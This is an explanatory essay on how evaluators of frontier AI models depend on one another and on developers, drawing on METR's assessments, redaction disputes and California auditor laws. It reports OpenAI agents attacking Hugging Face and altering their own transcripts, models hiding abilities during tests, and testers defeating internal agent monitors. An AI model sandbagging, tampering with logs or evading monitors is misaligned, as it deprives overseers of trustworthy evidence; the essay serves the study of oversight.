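# Recursive Verification in AI Oversight: When Each Evaluator Relies on Another

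## Who relies on whom in AI oversight

AI oversight covers the tests, reviews and rules by which people decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use. Most of it concerns frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies test their own models, outside organisations test some of them again, governments write rules, and everyone else uses the models or is affected by them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The paper defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives other people assurance.

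People who have not evaluated an AI system themselves have to decide whether to believe those who have. They can ask another body to judge whether the evaluators are reliable, but then they have to decide whether to believe that body. Recursive verification is this repetition, in which every evaluator seems to need another to check it.

The issue became practical in 2026. In late September, the heads of six AI companies signed a document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI named four organisations to assess its models from inside the company, and said that public reports from such assessors could give people a clearer view of the risks. Whether they do depends on what each party between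 the models and the public can see.

### One release, from test to trust

Suppose a company has a new model ready for release. The claim to verify is that the model will not give an untrained person useful help in making a biological weapon.

The company's safety team asks the model several hundred questions and reads the answers, or has a second AI model grade them. Nobody else will get as close to the system, and much of the industry's testing still stays inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). But the team still takes a fair amount on trust, including what the colleagues who trained the model say about which version it is testing. The team also relies on logs for some of its evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) that the system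 under audit usually generates these logs, and that the system, its provider or its host could alter them.

Somebody then writes the risk report, using the test results to reach a conclusion about danger. The executives who approve the release read the report, but few of them open a transcript. Two or three people have already relied on one another before any document leaves the company.

The next party is an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. In this imagined case it gets two weeks, the risk report, and an interface for questioning the model. It cannot see how the company trained the model, or whether the version behind the interface is the one that customers will get. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor works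 mainly from interface access, a limited amount of non-public material and the company's written statements, including statements about training. The second level is the first to include a method for confirming that the audited model matches the deployed one. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

Arrangements vary in practice. AI safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's assessors were getting less than the employee-like access its chief executive had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator can also add dependencies of its own. The outside investigators who studied the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

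The regulator receives only the evaluator's letter and the risk report. It can check that the evaluator has the right qualifications and has declared its conflicts of interest, and that the report covers every heading in the rules, but it has to rely on the two documents for what the model knows about pathogens. A government with its own laboratory would be better placed. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found problems that developers then fixed.

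Finally, the public hears that the model passed. People have some evidence of their own from using the model every day, but ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets reveal little about what a determined user could learn from it about a virus. For that, they rely on the system card, the report a company publishes with a new model, which can include few details about how the results were obtained, according to NPR.

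### What it takes for an assessment to hold

An oversight chain is a series of parties like this one, each of which bases its judgement of an AI system at least partly on another's judgement. Deferral means accepting another party's assessment without examining the evidence behind it. First-hand evidence is what a party observed or measured itself. A party can have first-hand evidence on one question and defer on another. The evaluator in the example has first-hand evidence about the model's answers but defers to the company on which model gave them.

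The verdict of a chain of evaluators deserves belief if it traces back to first-hand evidence and would probably have been different had the system been unsafe. How much the evaluators defer to one another does not settle whether the verdict meets these conditions.

In one, the evaluator receives the release version with its filters switched off and checks for itself that the file matches the one on the company's servers. For three weeks its staff, none of them trained in biology, follow the model's instructions for growing a harmless microbe that is about as difficult to handle as a dangerous one. The cultures die. The contract lets the evaluator publish whatever it finds. The regulator reads a four-page letter and the public reads a headline, so both defer almost completely, and yet the assessment holds, because a more capable model would have produced living cultures, a different letter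 and a refusal. (A model that recognised the test and hid its ability would break this chain too. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about exactly that.)

In the other case, the company tested its model in March, found it incompetent at biology and wrote an accurate report. In April it trained the model further on scientific papers. In May the evaluator reviewed the March report, judged the method sound and signed. The regulator confirmed that a qualified evaluator had signed, then signed too. This assessment does not hold, even though everyone signed honestly and the chain leads back to somebody's first-hand evidence. That evidence concerns the March version, and the file would be the same if the April training had made the model dangerous.

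A little arithmetic makes the second condition more exact. After an approval, the odds that a model is dangerous equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(approval | dangerous) / P(approval | safe).

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a chain of evaluators approves 95 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of dangerous ones. An approved model then has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 per cent before approval. If the chain approves 95 per cent of both, the chance stays at 10 per cent, no matter how many evaluators signed off.

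### Three ways a chain of justification can go

The question "who will guard the guards themselves?" comes from the sixth *Satire* of the Roman poet Juvenal, where friends recommend locking up a wife and the speaker answers that she will seduce the guards first. Some modern editors think the lines were added later. The question is now used outside the context of marriage, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz borrowed it for the title of his 2007 Nobel lecture. Juvenal's guards fail because they can be corrupted, but an oversight chain can also fail when every evaluator is honest, since honesty does not give an evaluator access to what it is judging.

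Ancient sceptics raised a more general version of this worry. Its key assumption, according to Middlebury's *The Agrippan Trilemma*, is that a reason can justify a person's belief only if the person also has justification for the reason. Asking for the reason behind each reason produces a series that goes on without end, runs in a circle or stops somewhere.

If every institution that checks another must itself be checked, the number of institutions keeps growing. An accreditation body vouches for the evaluator, an inspectorate for the accreditation body, and a parliamentary committee for the inspectorate. Writing around September 2024 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan asked whether audits of AI systems would need their own audits, and so on without end. He took some comfort from infinitism, a view in philosophy that accepts endless chains of reasons.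 According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, infinitists hold that no reason may repeat the belief it supports and that no reason suffices without a further one. Zweifel-Keegan added that each step has to contribute some justification, which institutions will find hard to achieve. A parliamentary committee that only reads and files the inspectorate's annual report, for example, lengthens the chain without contributing any. Budgets are also limited, so in practice the series ends at some last body, and its position in the series is no reason to believe it.

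Circles are harder to notice because each link looks normal on its own. A regulator accepts a company's test method because a respected evaluator uses it. The evaluator adopted the method because the regulator had accepted it in an earlier case. The company cites both. Zweifel-Keegan's other suggestion was coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together in a larger system. This has some force when the beliefs have separate origins, as when a laboratory result, a server log and an engineer's account all agree. But the documents in the circle agree because their writers copied from each other, so their agreement isn't independent support.

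A series of evaluators can end well or badly. *The Structure of Justification* separates a chain that ends in an unjustified belief from one that ends in a basic belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes basic beliefs as justified without depending on other beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Aristotle argued for such foundations by elimination, because he found circles and endless regresses implausible. In AI oversight, a series that ends badly often ends with a company's signed statement about how it trained a model, which everyone downstream accepts because they have no alternative. A it ends well when it reaches an end point, which is a check whose result a party can accept without trusting a further evaluator on that particular question. This is a weaker requirement than Aristotle's,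 because the laboratory with the dead cultures still trusts its thermometers and the firm that calibrated them, even though it doesn't need anybody's opinion of the model.

Philosophers still dispute which of the three shapes a person's beliefs should have, but the answer looks clearer for appeals to authority. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a sound chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence, because learning what others believe about a claim cannot establish that it is true.

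### Reasonable and empty deferral

Deferral can still be reasonable, and Hardwig's main point is that every complex society depends on it. In the ordinary case he describes, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for a belief, even if B could never follow A's reasons. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. A person who insisted on checking everything alone would end up with cruder beliefs than one who deferred.

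Hardwig also describes how knowledge can spread across a group. A knows one fact. C knows that A knows it, and knows what follows from it. D combines C's conclusion with somebody else's, and E knows only that D knows the result. Hardwig thinks the result still counts as known, perhaps by the group rather than by any single member. An assessment of an AI system could count as knowledge in the same way, with biologists, security engineers and training staff each supplying a part. But somebody has to be responsible for every step, including the inferences. The step from "the model failed our tests" to "the model will fail in use" is the one most likely to have nobody responsible for it. Alex Mallen of the research non-profit Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to make sure that test results mean much outside the test setting. An evaluator may supply the first statement and a regulator may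 need the second, and each may assume that the other has checked the inference.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of reasons B gains by deferring to A. Hardwig holds that B's reasons are evidence only for A's competence, not for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, by Almassi, rejects that thesis. The arithmetic above fits Almassi's view, since it lets an approval shift the odds. The dispute matters less than it might seem, because Hardwig's fallback is that B's reasons depend on A's either way, so if A never looked, B's trust has no basis.

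An expert's peers protect the ordinary layperson. Hardwig allows that laypeople have good grounds for refusing to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, lies, or covers for colleagues. Such bias matters less among peers because they can test the arguments and will detect it. A patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is still relying on others, but the chain of reliance now includes people who can judge cardiology. The problem in AI oversight arises when nobody in the chain can check the party relied on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Even a fully qualified outside scientist is in a layperson's position if she cannot examine the system.

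Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks that Hardwig gives novices too little credit. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use: experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who rate experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Someone weighing an AI evaluator's verdict can use a few of these. For example, NPR reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, has disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it has access to their unreleased models and free use of their products. Agreement from other experts is harder to find in a field of a few dozen organisations, and a track record of correct warnings about catastrophe can hardly exist yet.

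Deferral is reasonable, then, when the party that defers has some sign that somebody looked and would have reported trouble, but not when it would have deferred whether or not anybody looked. Goldman illustrates the difference with a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed. He hears a voice describing the passing traffic and has some reason to believe it. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions might still be right, but he no longer has a reason to think so, and hearing them repeated by someone who had listened to the same speaker would not give him one.

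### Why this matters most for catastrophe

For most products, the harm is limited if evaluators sometimes rely on each other and nobody runs the tests. If nobody had tested a new toaster, kitchen fires would reveal this within months and the maker would recall it. Brundage and colleagues note that independent scrutiny in other industries often began only after major disasters, and that the greatest AI risks call for foresight instead. A model that can help with a biological weapon may give no small warnings first, because it may behave well for every ordinary user until someone asks for that help.

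Such a model can pass every layer without anyone lying. Suppose the developer's team tested it with the filters on and left the unfiltered tests to the evaluator. The evaluator read "filter testing complete" in the risk report and spent its two weeks on other things. The regulator relied on both sign-offs. Each party had a sensible use for its limited time, and the omission seemed reasonable because there were other layers. A single reviewer who knew that nobody else would look might well have run the missing tests.

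Some evidence suggests that audit designs already contain this gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing how AI systems fit together, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor would be, and more than two-thirds of the audits made several actors jointly responsible for evaluation. Roughly two-thirds were concepts or proposals, so the figures better describe how people plan audits than how they carry them out. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential sources of risk.

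Good work at each layer doesn't remove the danger. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. An auditor might establish that a company's flagship product is tightly controlled while an internal model with wider permissions runs unexamined, or that each component is safe when the assembled system is not. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who propose a scale for grading how independent an audit is, concede that a top grade on a badly designed audit produces "only well-attested irrelevance". A regulator that reads an audit of the flagship product as a verdict on the whole company will wrongly believe that somebody has examined the internal model.

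## What outside evaluators must take from the developer

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its August 2025 release and concluded that GPT-5, or a slightly more advanced model, was unlikely to be able to speed up AI research enormously or keep itself running outside human control. METR gathered some of the evidence itself by giving the model software tasks and having an AI system review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out while it worked. The rest came from OpenAI's answers to what METR called an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), these answers made its staff more confident that the test results were not misleading.

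Readers of the published evaluation could not see exactly what OpenAI had said. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed the checklist's specific wording among the redactions, meaning the information METR removed from its published report at OpenAI's demand. He added that no redaction had changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that a company review was reasonable for a document METR did not intend as formal oversight.

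METR revealed more about this dependence in November 2025, when it evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It made its own measurements using 170 tasks for which it had estimates of how long a person needs, and calculated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. But it also published a summary of OpenAI's assertions, which it said it had not verified and was assuming to be true. Several appear below, with what METR needed each one for and what could follow if it were false.

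| What METR's conclusion required | What OpenAI asserted | What could follow if this were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to mislead evaluators | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A capable model could get low scores and show harmless-looking reasoning |
| METR had seen the model at its best | OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve performance | OpenAI's staff could get far more out of the model than METR measured |
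| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results | METR's result could be the exception among tests it never saw |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical tasks | Harm could begin inside the company, whatever happened after release |

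METR looked for signs that the model was holding back and found none in the model's reasoning, though it called its evidence weak. This check also relies on an assertion from OpenAI, because only OpenAI knows how it trained the model. If it had trained the model not to voice bad intentions, the reasoning would look harmless whatever the model was doing.

More testing cannot make up for a false assertion about training. In the earlier example, one model in ten is dangerous and 95 per cent of safe models pass. If every dangerous model tries its best and only 5 per cent of them pass, a model that passes has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous. If one dangerous model in five instead hides its ability on every task, the chance rises to about 2.7 per cent. Adding tasks until no dangerous model passed while trying its best would lower the chance only to 2.3 per cent, because the models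 that hide their ability would still pass.

Outside evaluators find it just as hard to see which models a company runs internally. METR wanted its conclusion to cover the following six months, so it projected the trend in task length forward. It started the projection from a date before the release, because OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally. In the worst case, the projection reached tasks of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which METR still considered too short for the catastrophes it had in mind. An OpenAI employee could have looked up when such models first ran inside the company, but METR had to guess at a safe margin. OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the projection, but readers don't know what that information was.

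The arrangement was much the same in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a second version that METR described as "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

### Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack

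After an incident, an outside investigator still depends on the company to find the records and hand them over. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one such investigation at OpenAI, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them on contract.

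The investigators were initially due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's internal investigation.

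OpenAI provided more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. This was far more first-hand evidence than METR had about GPT-5's training, but OpenAI had assembled it. On their second visit, the investigators asked how OpenAI had put the datasets together. They then pointed out gaps, and OpenAI prepared a more comprehensive set of transcripts for the third visit. The investigators learned only on that last visit that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name.

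The investigators did not know why many agents stopped early on 12 July, including large parts of two batches that had started at different times. The reason may be in system records that the transcripts do not include.

Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in the time they had, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the transcripts. It also helped supply the means of analyzing them by giving the investigators unusually high rate limits and free credits for AI models, of which they used about $400,000 worth.

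Agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though the changes were small as far as the investigators saw. That figure excludes any alterations that nobody noticed. Ghanem and Al-Bander's warning that a system under audit could change its own logs applies here. Even with every transcript, an investigator would need a second record, kept where the agents could not reach it, to be sure of the original contents.

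These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The messages show that hundreds of agents cooperated on the attack. Showing that the agents did nothing worse would require complete records, and Wijk and colleagues reported that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. An evaluator with a limited view can find a fault but cannot rule one out. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before its release, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so readers should not take their work as confirmation of the company's account.

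OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version of the report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 into the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledged considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

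### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can reduce some of this dependence by letting evaluators look things up for themselves. One way is to use embedded evaluators, who are external evaluators working inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

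CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, of which this arrangement is the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds the employee-like access.

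For the public, evaluators' right to publish matters as much as their access. If a company can block an unfavourable review, outsiders can't tell whether the review was blocked or never took place. Anthropic listed four conditions that evaluators of the most advanced models should meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, freedom to publish without prior restrictions, and enough access to learn how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work. The lowest tier does not meet all four.

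METR's terms go further. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (how the company builds its models internally) remain off limits.

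The limit on architecture could matter. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, it concluded in part that the architecture had not changed in a risky way. METR's staff at Anthropic would have to take the company's word about any such change in its models, despite having laptops and desks there.

Anthropic compared the scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily access, but banks don't choose their regulators. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, experts raised the question of independence, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

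METR had published its own proposals the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews let employees contradict the official account without a manager in the room. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether a developer's training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up its research. An evaluator could not answer any of these questions just by questioning a released model, even for months.

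OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Its nearest equivalent is the group of four assessors it named in November, whose access researchers found disappointing. METR's *Updates* also list a narrower exercise at OpenAI, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that the company uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR staff member had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Readers don't have to trust either company to believe that these weaknesses existed, because the testers found them themselves. If the testers had found nothing, readers would need to know how much of each system they had been able to attack, and the March exercise covered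 only a subset of Anthropic's.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR went deeper into a company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. Such acceleration affects how quickly new risks arrive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and used employee interviews and data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models.

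The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

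Other reasons for caution were that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

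The result depended on models that only Anthropic could measure. The company had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the blogger thezvi wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump and the pace otherwise didn't change. Even METR knew the unreleased models by codenames Anthropic had supplied, and understood that the company used different ones internally.

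Close access also gives evaluators weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had also already found that such estimates can be wrong. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

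METR had already raised the same problem with Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey (METR, 2026). Evaluators can reject a company's interpretation of its data even when they have to accept the data itself.

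Readers of the November assessment had much less chance to do that. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. Infobae reported that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

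A redaction matters more when the missing evidence is ambiguous. If any competent person would draw the same conclusion from a document, a trustworthy summary is nearly as good. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. METR's team did not fully agree either, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Another qualified group might have settled on 1.5 after reviewing the same material.

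Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

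The worry about a roadmap is a serious one, because an explanation of why research has sped up is also partly a set of instructions for speeding it up. But this means that the more precisely evidence shows what is causing the acceleration, the stronger the case for hiding it, so the public will tend to see the weaker evidence. Neither of McCandlish's reasons rules out showing the material to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality.

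McCandlish also said this assessment was separate from the embedded arrangement. The redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will use the narrower powers it described in October.

The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

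METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers with only the public report could not have checked whether it matched the private one.

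A developer can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. In its review of the February report, METR noted that Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that it summarised but did not publish. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a company made no important redactions if the evidence was never in the report.

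### How much each auditor took on trust

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 offer a way to compare these cases. At level 1, the auditor accepts much of what the company says. Level 2 includes a check on which model is in use. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Most of these cases came after the scale, so placing them on it requires judgement.

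METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fit level 1 almost exactly, because METR combined its own tests with written statements about training that it could not verify. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is also level 1, even with the extra version of the model and the unedited reasoning. SecureBio's review of one chapter of a company's own risk report is no higher than level 1.

The Hugging Face investigation is harder to classify because it reconstructed an event rather than assessing a model for release. The investigators saw more raw material than an ordinary level 1 audit would offer. But they had six days, OpenAI set the scope and assembled the datasets, and they had no separate copy of the logs to compare with the altered transcripts. Level 1 therefore seems right for what they could confirm.

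METR's November assessment went well beyond level 1 in the time it took and the range of internal data it covered. But Anthropic supplied the test scores for unreleased models. To match level 2's check on the model, METR would have to trace those scores back to the original test runs or repeat some of the tests itself. Embedded staff with their own access to internal tools are better placed to do this, so the October arrangement could plausibly reach level 2.

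None of the cases comes near level 4. In each, the company invited the evaluators and decided what they could see. METR's access at Anthropic still excludes whole categories of information, which an auditor who had to account for possible deception would want to examine first.

The levels describe what the auditor takes on trust, which can differ from what the public takes on trust. Sato said the redactions from the GPT-5 evaluation did not affect its conclusions, whereas Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions in November. METR had seen much more by then, but its readers probably saw a smaller share of the evidence that had persuaded it.

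## Who supervises the evaluators

METR needed no licence for this work. Readers who cannot see the evidence behind its November assessment might want a public body to confirm that METR is competent and honest, as public bodies do for laboratories that test drinking water. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that partly provide for this, and the European Union has long had layers of supervision for organisations that certify products. A body that licenses, inspects or disciplines evaluators is an auditor of auditors, and its value depends on what it examines.

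### How a licensing layer works

A standards organisation writes rules on the methods, equipment and records of a laboratory that measures lead in tap water. An accreditation body, which decides whether laboratories are competent, sends assessors to read the laboratory's procedures, check its instruments and watch a technician at work. The laboratory also has to measure samples whose lead content the sender already knows. If its figures are wrong, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation until the laboratory finds the cause, or withdraw it.

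An accreditation body learns most about a laboratory by sending it samples with known values, because a laboratory can have excellent paperwork and an instrument that reads low. AI evaluation has no good equivalent yet. A supervisor can check an evaluator's qualifications, contracts, finances and written methods, but nobody can send the evaluator a frontier model whose ability to cause a catastrophe is already known. With enough staff and access to the model, the supervisor could repeat one of the evaluator's tests, or plant a smaller fault to see whether the evaluator finds it. Without such checks, the supervisor can confirm that the evaluator is qualified but cannot confirm that its last verdict was right.

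Licensing can still exclude an evaluator that would approve anything for a fee, which makes an approval stronger evidence of safety. It does much less about a competent evaluator that tested the wrong version of a model.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates a designation for auditors called "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. To write the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

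The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor. It has to consider misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence. But the annual report that each designated auditor must send to the agency and the legislature only has to cover the auditor's methods, funding and governance, and any changes to its application. It doesn't have to include the auditor's findings or whether later events proved them wrong. The law gives the agency no power to test a model or repeat an audit, and no developer has to hire a designated auditor.

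Earlier versions of the bill would have given approval much more weight. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one in which the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later version would have had a state commission set both minimum and more advanced standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law contains neither the presumption nor the commission. A court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. This seems safer while nobody knows how good the audits will be, because a mistaken certificate would have protected the developer as well as misleading the public.

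Its companion, AB 1405, sets up a public register. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law must first register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors supply their own details, including any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and their standard procedure, from which they may redact trade secrets. The agency gives each auditor a number and publishes the details, but the law does not require it to check them first. The register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

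Supervision under AB 1405 starts mainly when somebody complains. The agency may then investigate and demand information. After giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, it may remove the auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. If the auditor is a licensed accountant in good standing, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. That board can spot a missing signature or an undeclared shareholding, but it would struggle to tell whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was too easy.

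Two of the law's duties could help a later investigator. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, and their reports must describe matters they did not assess and material gaps in their access. An auditor that never confirmed which model it was testing would probably have to disclose this in its report, though the developer is the only party the law requires it to give the report to.

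Governor Gavin Newsom also assembled a group of experts to report in November 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* says the group will recommend whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. SB 813 leaves the second question to the agency and its working groups.

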